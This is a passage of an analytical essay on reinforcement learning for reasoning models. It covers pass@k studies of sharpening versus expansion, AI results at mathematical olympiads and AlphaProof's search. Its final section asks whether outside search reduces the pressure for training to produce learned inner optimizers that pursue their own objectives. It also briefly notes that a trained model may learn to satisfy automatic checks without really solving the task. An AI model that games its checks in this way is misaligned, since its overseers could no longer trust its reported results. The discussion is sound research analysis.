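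In the earlier example with five answer options, 40 per cent of samples reason soundly and the rest guess, so p = 0.4, α = 1 and β = 0.2. Sound samples score 0.48 above the average and guesses 0.32 below it. Training therefore favors sound reasoning overall, although it also rewards lucky guesses.

This argument applies only to problems where the samples include both right and wrong answers. It explains how training makes sound solutions more frequent where the model already finds some, so it doesn't settle whether training produces sharpening or expansion.

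The measurements are more relevant, but they conflict with hand checks by Yue and colleagues, who read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5 per cent of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K and for five of six in AIME 2024. These checks cover few problems, while Wen and colleagues rely on an automatic judge. If that judge occasionally approves faulty reasoning, then over 1,024 samples it will credit a model with problems the model never solved properly. It could also penalize models that write tersely by rejecting solutions that skip steps.

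Programming is a useful test case because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues still found that the starting models solved more problems than the trained ones at large k. Wen and colleagues cite an opposite result by Chen and colleagues (2025), whose trained model kept its lead on LiveCodeBench v6, a recent set of programming problems.

### Problems gained and lost

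Two models can have the same pass@k and solve different problems. Wu and colleagues therefore compared starting and trained models problem by problem, in mathematics and, for most models, also in science, programming, factual questions and puzzles. They drew between 1,024 and 16,384 samples per problem for most comparisons and 256 for the small model OLMo-2-1B. A problem counts as gained if only the trained model solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did:

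| Trained model | Gained, out of those the starting model failed | Lost, out of those the starting model solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 48 of 841 (5.7%) | 175 of 2,563 (6.8%) |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 28 of 633 (4.4%) | 56 of 2,771 (2.0%) |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 16 of 453 (3.5%) | 23 of 2,497 (0.9%) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 83 of 682 (12.2%) | 104 of 865 (12.0%) |

Every model tested lost more problems than it gained, so coverage shrank. But most of the starting models had already solved the large majority of the problems and had few left to gain. The percentage of failed problems that were gained was often at least as high as the percentage of solved problems that were lost. Some of the gains and losses will be due to chance.

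In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues set out to expand a model's abilities through training. They suggested that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and had trained on a single subject. Their method trains for much longer, penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model and periodically replaces that copy. They reported that prolonged training does expand a model's abilities, most of all where the starting model is weak.

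Wu and colleagues' tests of the first ProRL version partly support this. On three kinds of puzzle, including coloring a graph with 20 vertices, it stayed ahead of the starting model up to the largest number of attempts shown. On another graph-coloring task, it answered 96 per cent of questions correctly in one attempt, compared with 12 per cent for the starting model, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, it scored 28 per cent with one attempt, compared with 4 per cent for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30 per cent and the starting model 40 per cent.

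Further training can also undo gains. In a separate experiment with another 1.5-billion-parameter model, Wu and colleagues tracked which olympiad problems it could solve with 256 samples each. After 30 training steps, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22. After 300 steps, it had gained only 5 and lost 61.

The training method also made a difference. Two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were trained on the same data set, one with reinforcement learning and the other with supervised training, which imitates given solutions. On Minerva, reinforcement learning gave the better pass@1, 41 per cent to 36. But supervised training raised pass@256 from the base model's 63 per cent to 67, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 55.

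### Borrowing four per cent of the tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, asked which changes in a model's output account for the improvement from reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. With 16 samples per problem and at most 8,192 tokens per sample, pass@1 rose from 10.00 to 19.32 per cent. They then changed how the base model generates text, without changing its weights, and measured how much of the gain each change recovered.

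They first tried power sampling, which samples solutions in proportion to their probability raised to the fourth power. A program can't calculate this for every possible solution, so it repeatedly rewrites parts of one and accepts or rejects each rewrite based on how probable the old and new versions are. Karan and Du (2025) had reported that this came close to the performance of reinforcement learning on MATH-500.

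In Zhang and colleagues' tests, power sampling raised the base model's pass@1 on MATH-500 from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, compared with 84.4 per cent for the trained model. On AIME it did not consistently improve on ordinary sampling or meaningfully improve on always choosing the most likely token. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, so the length limit may have contributed to the failure.

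This result rules out only the kind of sharpening that power sampling does, which favors solutions that already have high probability under the base model. Reinforcement learning instead favors solutions that a checker has accepted. On hard problems, the base model's probabilities are evidently a poor substitute for the checker.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the base and trained models side by side. At each position, a program compared the two models' most likely next tokens. If they differed, it used the trained model's token; otherwise, it sampled from the base model. About 4 per cent of the tokens came from the trained model, or roughly 250 in an average response of 6,217 tokens. Pass@1 reached 18.44 per cent, recovering 90.5 per cent of the gain from training (95 per cent confidence interval 77 to 109 per cent).

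The first borrowed token was always "Alright", which is how the trained model usually begins. Forcing only this word on the base model raised its pass@1 to 13.23 per cent, achieving about a third of the full gain. The later tokens contributed more, and no simple rule reproduced their effect. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered the base model's pass@1 to 4.48 per cent. In a sample of successful responses, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Training apparently taught the model which word suits which place rather than a general habit of pausing.

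A larger run, with at least 256 samples per problem, compared the three ways of generating solutions:

| Samples per problem | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model no longer outperforms the base model at 256 samples, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But the combination of the two solved 6.1 percentage points more problems than the trained model alone, a statistically significant difference. Using the trained model for a random 92 per cent of attempts and the base model for the rest solved only 61.45 per cent, so the benefit came from combining them within a single solution. The trained model's choices therefore help with problems that it doesn't solve by itself in 256 attempts. It may fail on these problems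 alone because its outputs have become too alike. In 16 responses to a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, the combination 9.7 and the trained model 3.2.

Zhang and colleagues don't claim that training created new reasoning. The combination's lead over the base model at 256 samples could be due to chance, and the combination needs both networks at every step. Their detailed tests cover only one small model, though a run with Qwen3-8B gave a similar pattern. At 256 samples, the base model scored 68.3 per cent, the trained model 66.8 and the combination 72.5.

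### A trained model that stays ahead

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case of expansion in *AuxSpec*. Their models translate English programming problems into formal Lean specifications that define the valid inputs and correct outputs. The team first fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on about 19,500 examples, partly collected by expert iteration. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 on 300 test problems from 18.7 to 65.7 per cent.

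Even with 256 samples, the fine-tuned model solved fewer problems (85.7 per cent) than the trained model solved with 8 (88.2 per cent). With 256 samples, the trained model solved 96.3 per cent, including 33 problems that the fine-tuned model did not solve, and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved.

The reward in this training gave partial credit. For example, a specification that failed to compile earned 0.1, and one that compiled but failed its tests earned 0.2. In 37 per cent of the sample groups for specification tasks, no sample passed every check, so the model would have learned nothing from them under a pass-or-fail reward. With partial credit, scores differed within 88 per cent of these groups, so training could favor the higher-scoring failures. The model also practiced repairing its own rejected outputs using error messages.

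The comparison probably overstates the expansion relative to the original Qwen3.8-27B. Fine-tuning had reduced the model's general abilities, lowering its score on the 2025 AIME problems from 84.1 to 31.0 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 69.3. Some of the gain on specifications may likewise come from recovering ability that fine-tuning had suppressed. Wang and colleagues did not run the original model with 256 samples.

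The trained model could also have learned to satisfy the automatic checks, since training and testing used the same criteria. But experts confirmed 90 of 100 accepted outputs, and the gains carried over to Verina, a set of problems with a different scoring method. The fine-tuned model was still improving at 256 samples, gaining 2.7 points from the last doubling, so it might solve some of the 33 problems with thousands more samples.

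### When training expands, and what this puts into the weights

With a pass-or-fail reward, progress on problems that no sample solves has to come from generalizing from other problems, and this can turn sharpening into expansion. Suppose a solution takes 20 independent steps and the starting model gets each one right half the time. About one sample in a million is then fully correct. Training on easier problems that use the same steps might raise the success rate per step to 80 per cent. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do, but about one sample in 87 is now fully correct, and 256 samples have a 95 per cent chance of including a correct solution.

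Expansion therefore seems most likely when the starting model has the necessary steps but rarely combines them, as with an unfamiliar type of task, and when the reward gives partial credit. Solutions from a stronger model can supply missing steps. Training is more likely to produce mostly sharpening when pretraining has covered the subject well, the reward is pass-or-fail, and training makes the outputs more alike. Most of the mathematics results fit this second pattern, although no experiment has varied all these conditions separately.

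The amount of selection that training has moved into the weights can be estimated in bits. On AIME, one sample from Zhang and colleagues' trained model did slightly worse than the best of four from the base model, chosen by a perfect selector, a gain of about 2 bits. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, eight samples from the trained model did better than 256 from the fine-tuned one, a factor of more than 32, or more than 5 bits. The improvement in the 20-step example is equivalent to 13.6 bits. These numbers measure only the effect of training on the output, so they can't show whether the network produces it by an internal search or by better rules of thumb.

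If training only sharpens the starting model, drawing many samples from that model and checking them shows in advance which problems the trained model will be able to solve. But if training expands the model's abilities, this test can miss some of them. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the trained model solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned starting model had missed in 256 samples.

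## Do Olympiad results show models surpassing the people they learned from?

Pass@k compares a trained model with its starting version, so even a clear case of expansion doesn't show how the model compares with people. To compare models with people, AI companies and journalists often use the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for students under 20. Each country sends up to six contestants, who get four and a half hours for three problems on each of two days. Each problem is worth up to seven points, for a maximum score of 42.

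### What a score can and cannot show

Olympiad problems are new each year, so a model whose training ended before the contest can't have memorized their solutions. Contestants also have to write full proofs, so guessing the answer earns little. *MathArena* (2025) tested language models on recent competitions, and the best models outperformed the top 1 per cent of human participants overall. But the models scored below 40 per cent on the 2025 IMO, where human judges look for gaps in the proofs that checking only the final answers would miss.

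A correct solution to an IMO problem can't go beyond what humans collectively know, because the setters must solve each problem before using it. The contestants are also a poor stand-in for the people who wrote a model's training data. Contestants are teenagers with an average of 90 minutes per problem, while the people behind the training data include professional mathematicians and former medalists. Scores are also capped at 42, so a model that barely solved the six problems would get the same score as one that could have solved much harder ones.

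### The record since 2024

AI systems went from silver level to claims of full marks in two years:

| Year | System | Points out of 42 | Who graded the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | Two independent experts, using the IMO's rules |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | The IMO, which certified the score |
| 2025 | Experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 | Former IMO medalists |
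| 2026 | Nemotron system (NVIDIA) | 30 | Official IMO graders |
| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 42 (claimed) | The organizers, according to press reports |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 (claimed) | The organizers, according to the company |
| 2026 | Four models tested by an investor | 42 each | AI agents based on Claude |

Google DeepMind (2024) announced the silver-level result soon after the contest. The score was one point short of gold, but the system took two to three days to solve some problems. A year later, both gold-level systems kept to the contestants' time limit, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, and only about a tenth of the human contestants scored as well. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that only Google's score was officially certified.

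The full marks of 2026 are less well documented. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) bases its report of them on statements by Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. Xiaohongshu said it received the problems only after the students had finished and submitted its solutions to the organizers for grading. Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reports the company's score as fact. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) adds that the organizers graded both companies' entries. These July reports quote the companies and not the organizers, so the two scores are best treated as claims.

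Outside tests make such scores plausible. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI and reported full marks for all four. But Jurnalul notes that AI agents did the grading, and such graders can give marks that are too high. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) provides stronger support, though a developer with a product to promote ran its tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems, a different model checked each proof, and three past IMO medalists reviewed those checks.

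### How AlphaProof found its proofs

AlphaProof relied on selection more explicitly than any other system in the table. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

AlphaProof needs problems written in Lean. In 2024, experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand, but their attempts to translate Problem 5 failed throughout the first day. Lean's library lacked many concepts of olympiad geometry, so the geometry problem went to AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system.

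Some problems require an answer as well as a proof, such as finding all functions with a certain property. Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 answers to each of these, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It eliminated 99 per cent of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98 per cent for Problem 2, but only 7 per cent for Problem 6. This is verifier filtering, in which a language model proposes answers and Lean selects among them. If only one of the 500 answers is right, finding it takes about 9 bits of selection.

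AlphaProof then looks for a proof. Lean proofs are made of tactics, short commands that each change what remains to be proved. A proof that some prime is larger than n might start with a tactic that defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. Lean then displays the known facts and the remaining goals. A network with 3 billion parameters reads this display, proposes several next tactics and estimates how many steps remain. Lean runs each tactic and rejects the invalid ones.

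A tree search decides which partial proof to extend. At a state s, it follows the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (N(s,a) + 1).

Here π(a|s) is the probability the network gives to the tactic, τ is a temperature, and N(s,a) is the number of times the search has followed that tactic. The sum totals these counts over all tactics available at s, and c(s) sets the weight of exploration. Q(s,a) equals γ^(T−1), where T is the estimated number of steps left and γ is a discount factor below 1, so Q is higher for shorter proofs. The second term is large for tactics to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks each time the search follows them.

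When a tactic splits a goal into several that all need a proof, the search prioritizes the one that looks hardest. It also draws more tactics from the network at states it keeps returning to.

This is step-by-step selection, but Lean checks only whether each step is valid, so the network has to estimate whether the step brings the proof closer to completion. Part of the selector is therefore learned. A wrong estimate can only waste time, though, because Lean still checks the finished proof.

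### Training on proofs and on variants of a problem

The network started as a predictor. Its developers pretrained it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then trained it to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of Lean proofs written by people.

AlphaProof then learned mostly from its own successes. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems into roughly 80 million Lean statements, often several per problem. Many translations were inaccurate, but they were still statements to prove or refute. AlphaProof attempted both. The developers discarded the failures and trained the network on the steps of the proofs and refutations that Lean accepted. This is expert iteration, except that a tenth of each training batch still came from Mathlib.

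The loop also reduced the search needed. The final network solved about 30 per cent of past IMO problems with only 300 search simulations, a level earlier versions couldn't reach even with far more search.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof runs the same loop again on a single problem. Over repeated rounds, Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of it, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof tries to prove or refute them, trains a copy of its network on the successes and keeps retrying the original. Some variants will be easy enough to learn from even if the network can't yet solve the original. Each of AlphaProof's three solutions in 2024 took two to three days of this training. One was for Problem 6, which only five contestants solved.

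Hubert and colleagues measured how much the extra computation helped on 258 past IMO problems outside geometry and 189 from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. They measured it in time on a TPU, Google's AI chip:

| Computation per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
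| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times as long solved another 10.5 per cent of the IMO problems. Training on variants, using a thousand times as much computation as the longer search, solved another 14.6 per cent. Even the two-minute result includes some tree search and Lean's checks, so the table doesn't show what the network could do alone. The gains varied by subject. With the most computation, AlphaProof solved 75.7 per cent of the number theory problems but only 20.3 per cent of the combinatorics problems (those about counting and arrangement). Both problems it failed to solve in 2024 were in combinatorics.

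### Proofs in ordinary language

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes both gold-level systems of 2025 as working in natural language from end to end, so no formal checker chose their proofs. Selection can still happen within a single chain of thought, when a model notices a gap in its draft and tries another approach, or between separate drafts, when a program has the model compare them. The final score doesn't show how much each kind of selection contributed.

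Results from publicly available models give some idea of what external selection could add at the time. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the released models that MathArena tested on the 2025 problems. With a best-of-4 procedure, it solved a problem of moderate difficulty but remained well below medal-winning systems. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then built a program that had publicly available models repeatedly check and revise their drafts. Moshkov and colleagues report that this program reached gold level.

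The two tests may have used different graders or amounts of computation, so checking and revision may not explain the whole difference. Still, the contrast fits Epoch AI's view that Deep Think mostly realized potential that existing models already had. Months earlier, an Epoch AI writer had judged that OpenAI's small model o3-mini had much of what it needed to solve many problems in the American olympiad, and that only minor improvements were missing.

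NVIDIA's system for the 2026 contest is much better documented because Moshkov and colleagues released its code, models and training data. It used three versions of the language model Nemotron 3 Ultra: the standard version, one trained on proofs and critiques written by a DeepSeek model, and one trained by reinforcement learning on its own proofs. All three wrote proofs, and the two specially trained versions also judged them during the search.

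In the first round, each of the three versions wrote 16 drafts for each of eight prompts that suggested different strategies, for a total of 384 drafts per problem. The two judging versions each assessed every draft eight times. The program accepted a proof only if it was judged complete and correct all 16 times. If no draft passed, the program selected up to 16 of the best, returned them to the three versions with the judges' criticisms, and collected 192 revisions. It could run up to eight rounds. In a final stage, all three versions scored the remaining candidates to choose which proof to submit.

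Moshkov and colleagues tested parts of this procedure on 30 olympiad-level problems, worth up to 210 points. A jury of three models from other companies graded the selected proofs:

| Proofs available to the selector, per problem | Points out of 210 |
|---|---|
| 128 first drafts by the reinforcement-learning version | 135 |
| 256 first drafts by the same version | 139 |
| 128 of its drafts and 64 by the version trained on DeepSeek's work | 159 |
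| 384 first drafts by all three versions | 158 |
| The same 384 drafts and up to seven rounds of revisions | 188 |

Doubling the drafts from one version added only four points, while adding 64 drafts from another version added 24. The two versions tended to solve different problems, so pooling their drafts helped more than taking more from either one. Revision added another 30 points. The result in the last row also involved a stricter panel and a fuller final selection, which may account for part of that increase.

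Moshkov and colleagues tested the strict panel on 300 proofs, most of them difficult to judge. It accepted about 1 per cent of the proofs that the jury considered wrong, but rejected 81 per cent of those that the jury considered right. On this set, passing the panel multiplied the odds that a proof was right by about 16, which is 4 bits of selection. Accepting proofs with only 14 favorable judgments out of 16 raised the share of wrong proofs accepted to 17 per cent. The developers preferred the strict rule because a false acceptance ends the search, while a rejected proof can still be revised or submitted later.

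At the contest, official graders gave the system full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6, for a total of 30, just above the gold cutoff of 29. The internal judges and the outside jury of models had both estimated about 32 because they overrated the same two proofs. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot the models share. More computation with the same judges might not correct it, though it can produce better proofs. After more than eight hours, the search found a new solution to Problem 6 that human mathematicians unofficially gave four points out of seven.

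It is unclear what role selection played in the two systems with claimed full marks. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports that Xiaohongshu ruled out hints, edits and any human choice among several solutions. A program could still have made that choice. The newspaper says neither company had published enough technical detail to compare their number of attempts or computing power.

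### Problems that no author had solved

An open problem is a stricter test, because no author in the training data has knowingly published a solution. Several early successes were on problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several of these problems, and Harmonic's Aristotle system translated them into Lean.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* says that mathematicians generally consider these problems relatively easy. Some weren't open. Problem 397 turned out to be from a 2012 test for choosing China's IMO team, so a solution already existed. Problem 728 was open but minor, and known methods were enough to solve it. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but someone has to search the literature to find out whether it is new.

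A program can also find a new proof because nobody had tried hard enough, even if a specialist could have found it. Suppose a specialist would need a month to investigate each of 1,000 neglected questions and would settle one in twenty. Investigating them all would take more than 80 years. A program with the same success rate that runs many attempts at once could settle about 50 in a few weeks. It would do something no author had done because it was faster and cheaper, not because it had better ideas.

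Reports of individual successes also leave out the failures. A company that tries 1,000 open problems and settles 30 can announce 30 discoveries, although its success rate is 3 per cent. Adamczewski and Bloom's test on 68 open conjectures avoids this problem by fixing the set and the budget in advance. GPT-6 Astra's success rate of 3 per cent was low, but settling even one truly open conjecture is stronger evidence that a model has surpassed people than any olympiad score, because nobody had a solution beforehand.

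Hubert and colleagues also point out that Olympiad problems draw on a fixed stock of concepts, while research often requires new ones. A system could therefore become very good at finding proofs with existing concepts and still be poor at deciding which new concepts would be useful.

### Which author ceilings do the results pass?

Where we know how a system was trained, its developers took a base model and trained it further on selected outputs. The scores therefore show how far a predictor can get with further training and selection, but not that its ordinary samples can exceed its human authors.

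All the medal-level systems almost certainly surpass the typical author of mathematical text on the internet. In 2026, only 55 of 666 contestants won gold, and the contestants were among the best young mathematicians in their countries. AlphaProof is harder to judge, because it imitated Lean proofs written by experts, and nobody measured how well those experts would do on the same problems. But with the amount of search held constant, its success rate on unseen problems rose steadily above that of the network that had only imitated the experts' proofs.

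None of the olympiad results shows a model surpassing the best author it learned from. Seven students also got full marks in 2026, and some authors in the training data could presumably do the same, especially with days to work. An IMO score also can't exceed the pooled ceiling if the pool includes the problem setters, who already had solutions.

A model that solves a truly open problem, such as Problem 728, can surpass the best author in the limited sense that no individual author had produced a proof. But if the proof only combines known methods, mathematicians working together could have found it too. Such a proof exceeds the pooled ceiling only if pooling means collecting existing solutions and not combining the methods behind them.

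Much of AlphaProof's success came from outside selection. Lean checked the steps of its search and verified the proofs and refutations that made up most of its later training data. For recent language models, how much selection during use helps depends on how strong the model already is. *AutoFyn Technical Report* compares models in their providers' coding agents with the same models in AutoFyn, a program that runs an outside improvement loop without changing their weights. On the 2026 problems, AutoFyn raised the score of GLM 5.2, a model with publicly available weights, from 20.7 to 32.0. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.0 points. Claude Fable 5 could not improve because it already had full marks in its provider's agent.

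If selection explains Claude Fable 5's result, much of that selection probably took place during training or within its own reasoning. None of the weaker models solved Problem 3 in 18 runs across both kinds of agent, which shows that a loop around a model can't make up for everything the model lacks.

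## Does search outside the network remove the need for an optimizer inside?

If a program outside a network does the searching, the network may not need to search internally. We would then have less reason to fear that training will produce a learned optimizer, which is a network that searches among options according to its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues made this argument in 2019, when discussing what might make learned optimizers more or less likely.

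### Where the optimization can come from

The argument begins with a hypothesis that reaching a given level of performance always takes some minimum amount of optimization. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and most of the policies a network could follow are bad. Narrowing them down to the good ones takes bits of optimization, just as choosing among samples takes bits of selection. If one policy in a million is good enough, finding it takes about 20 bits.

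Training can supply these bits by adjusting the weights until the network has good rules of thumb. The network can also supply them each time it runs, by searching for a good action in its current situation. Hubinger and colleagues think training supplies most of the bits in many systems, because developers use far more computation to train a network than to run it. They see chess, Go and shogi as exceptions. The best programs for these games add a tree search written by programmers, and without that search, a network would plausibly have to learn something similar to play chess well.

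It seems to follow that the stronger the hand-written search is, the less optimization the network has to do. Hubinger and colleagues write that such a search "might decrease the benefit of mesa-optimization", and later that it could remove "some of the incentives" for it. They don't claim that a network attached to such a search will contain no search of its own.

They also have in mind a network that supplies only the objective, while the program does the searching. In best-of-n sampling from a language model, the network instead supplies the candidates and a selector scores them. The argument covers this case only if a network can produce good candidates without searching for them.

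An experiment with the board game Hex supports the idea that training and outside search can replace each other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that can learn several games. On a 9 by 9 board, ten times as much training computation made up for a fifteenfold cut in search during play, until the search looked at only a single position. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra training gave the networks better rules of thumb or a search of their own.

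Jones had thought that computation during play was much cheaper than computation in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them.

### A toy model

Hubinger and colleagues built a toy model on the same contrast. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits of optimization in total. Building an inner search that contributes x bits whenever the network runs uses up f(x) of them, and training divides the rest equally among the N kinds of situation. The optimization available in each situation is then

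(P − f(x))/N + x.

In the model, training arrives at the x that makes this sum largest, with f(x) no greater than P. Another bit of inner search increases the sum as long as it takes fewer than N bits of training. More varied situations therefore favor inner search, because the network can use all x bits on the situation it is in.

For a numerical example, let P be 1,000 bits and let f(x) be 5x², so that a stronger inner search is increasingly expensive to build:

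| Kinds of situation (N) | Best x | Bits per situation without inner search | Bits per situation with the best x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 100.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 14.1 | 1 | 14.1 |

An inner search hardly helps when there are ten kinds of situation, but when there are 1,000, the whole budget goes into it because rules of thumb would get only one bit each.

Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable assumptions. Real situations have much in common, so a rule learned in one often helps in another, and the effective N is smaller than the number of situations. Training may also fail to find the best x. It changes the weights in small steps, and half of a search algorithm may be no better than none, in which case nothing leads training towards the complete version. A network can also do only a limited amount of computation before it answers,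 which limits x even if more search would help.

### Adding search from outside

The original model has no term for hand-written search. A simple extension, which Hubinger and colleagues did not make, adds s bits of outside search to every situation:

(P − f(x))/N + x + s.

Whether outside search makes inner search less useful depends on what the developers want. Suppose there are 100 kinds of situation and the developers need 15 bits in each. Without outside search, the network needs an inner search of 10 bits. If outside search supplies 3 bits, equivalent to choosing among 8 candidates, an inner search of about 2.3 bits is enough. If it supplies 5 bits, equivalent to choosing among 32, the network needs no inner search.

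Now suppose training makes performance as high as possible. The outside search adds the same s to the sum for every x, so the best x is still 10. The whole system gets better, but an inner search is as useful as before. Companies that compete for the highest scores are closer to this case than to the one with a fixed target.

Simple addition may also be wrong, because the two searches can find the same improvements. If the outside search would have found half of what the inner search contributes, each inner bit adds only half a bit, and the best x falls from 10 to 5. The searches can also help each other. For example, an inner search that runs two moves ahead may make every evaluation in the outside search more accurate. If each inner bit then adds 1.2 bits, the best x rises to 12. The effect on a real network depends on how much the searches overlap and on whether the training takes the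 overlap into account.

### Selecting from a frozen predictor

In best-of-n sampling, voting and verifier filtering, training ends before selection begins. The selector's choices don't change the weights, so they can't make an inner search more or less likely to develop. In the toy model, x is already fixed when someone adds s.

If pretraining has produced a search inside the network, the network can run that search again for every sample. The selector may even make the search's results more common in the final output, because it keeps the samples that score best and has no information about how the network produced them.

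Selection can still reduce the pressure indirectly by changing what developers train. A developer who gets good enough results from 1,000 samples of a small predictor doesn't need to train a larger one, and Hubinger and colleagues expect larger networks to have more room for learned optimizers. This advantage disappears if the developer then uses the same selector with the strongest predictor available.

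### Training a network on the results of a search

AlphaZero's network proposes moves for a tree search and estimates who will win. Its training depends on the search, and as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains, it pushes the network's proposals to fit the policy that the search produces. If the search gives move a a share π(a) of its visits and the network gives it probability p(a), the loss for a position is

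−Σₐ π(a) · log p(a).

This loss is lowest when the network predicts the result of the whole search in a single pass. It doesn't measure how much the network adds to the search, so training rewards the network fully even for finding a move that the outer search would have found anyway, and ignores any overlap between inner and outer search. The outer search therefore makes the network's target harder and doesn't reduce its work.

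The same is true of the estimates of who will win. Suppose White can win only with a sacrifice that leads to checkmate four moves later. Players guided by a search will find the sacrifice, and the game will go into the training data as a win for White. To predict that result, the network has to recognize the pattern or work out the moves.

One reply is that recognizing patterns may be enough, and that a single pass through a network leaves little room for calculation. The search also calls the network again at each new position, so the search itself can find the later moves. Hubinger and colleagues similarly expect limits on computing time to favor rules of thumb over inner search.

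But *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that the network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that works like AlphaZero, learned to look ahead even though the engine also has a tree search. With the search switched off, the network represents future moves in certain positions and uses them to choose its present move. This shows that training can produce look-ahead inside a network even when an outside search already provides it. It doesn't prove that Leela's network is a learned optimizer, because looking ahead along one good line doesn't require comparing many lines by an explicit objective.

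However, when a network guides a search, the search can make up for some of the network's misjudgments. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tested a network from the Leela project on 100,000 chess puzzles without a search. It solved 93.9 per cent of them, and in 71 per cent of its failures the solution was its second choice. A search would usually have examined that move too, so this kind of mistake matters much less when the network guides a search than when it has to play its first choice.

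Miłosz and colleagues also point out that the visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that doesn't search. The search spreads its visits over several reasonable moves, and a network trained on these counts learns to do the same. The network is therefore a good source of candidate moves, but not necessarily the strongest possible player on its own.

### Training a language model for best-of-n

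Developers can also train a language model for use with a selector. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward of a single output. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) defines the alternative as maximizing the value of a set of k outputs under the procedure that will use them. For best-of-k, this value is the reward of the best output in the set. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) contrasts this approach with BoNBoN, which trains a model so that one sample can replace best-of-n.

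With a pass-or-fail reward and a perfect selector, the quantity to maximize is pass@k, or 1 − (1−p)^k on a problem that the network solves with probability p per sample. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, use the fact that its gradient is the ordinary gradient for a single sample multiplied by

k(1−p)^(k−1).

For k = 32, the multiplier has these values:

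| Chance that one sample is right | Training signal compared with ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 31 times as strong |
| 1% | 23 times as strong |
| 10% | 1.2 times as strong |
| 50% | about 0.00000001 times as strong |

In this kind of training, outside selection reduces the pressure on the network to improve on problems it already solves often. If half of its samples are right, 32 samples almost always include a correct one, so training barely improves the network further on that problem. But selection also makes the training signal up to 32 times as strong on problems the network rarely solves, and these may well be where planning would help most.

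For any single problem, both kinds of training push the weights in the same direction. So if a slightly better inner search would raise the network's success rate on a hard problem, training for best-of-32 also favors that search.

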